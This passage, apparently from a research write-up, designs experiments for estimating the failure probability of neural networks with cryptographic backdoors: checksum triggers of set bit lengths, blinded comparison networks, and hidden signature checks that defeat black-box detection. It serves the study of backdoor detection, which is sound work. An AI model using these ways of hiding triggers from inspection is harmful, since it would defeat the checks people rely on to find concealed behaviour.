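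### What a test with a cryptographic trigger would need

To test an estimator on a cryptographic trigger, experimenters would need a network whose failure probability they know without measuring it. They could use the simple checksum backdoor. If every input coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, a network that fails whenever the checksum matches an n-bit secret fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With a 20-bit secret, 4.3 billion runs would produce about 4,000 failures, enough to confirm the calculated probability. The experimenters could then lengthen the secret to 40, 60 and 128 bits to find the length at which the estimates become inaccurate.

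They would also need comparison networks, because an estimator that always returned 2⁻⁴⁰ would look perfect on a set of networks that all had 40-bit secrets. One solution is to give half of the networks a 60-bit secret and not tell the people running the estimator which ones. Using two nonzero probabilities also avoids the infinite Itakura–Saito loss that occurs when the true probability is zero. An estimator that returned 2⁻⁶⁰ for every network would have an Itakura–Saito loss of about a million on those with 40-bit secrets, but a squared error of less than 10⁻²⁴.

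The estimator's access matters as much as its score. With queries alone, it should fail to tell the two kinds of network apart, by the proof about black-box backdoors. With the weights, it should be able to find a plain checksum, and a failure would count against the estimator because no cryptography hides the checksum. The more interesting comparison is between an estimator that has only the weights of a network with a hidden check and one that also has a record of how the attacker built the network.

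Building a network with a well-hidden check for the trigger is the hardest part, because indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical. The backdoor in random Fourier features does not need obfuscation, but it is a poor substitute. It barely changes the failure rate on natural inputs, and the experimenters could not ask for an estimate on triggered inputs without describing them, which would reveal the key.

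A readable signature check would allow a different test that is feasible now. The experimenters could ask for the failure probability on inputs that carry a valid signature under the verification key in the network. They could measure this probability by signing a few thousand inputs with the signing key, while an estimator without that key would have to derive it from the weights.
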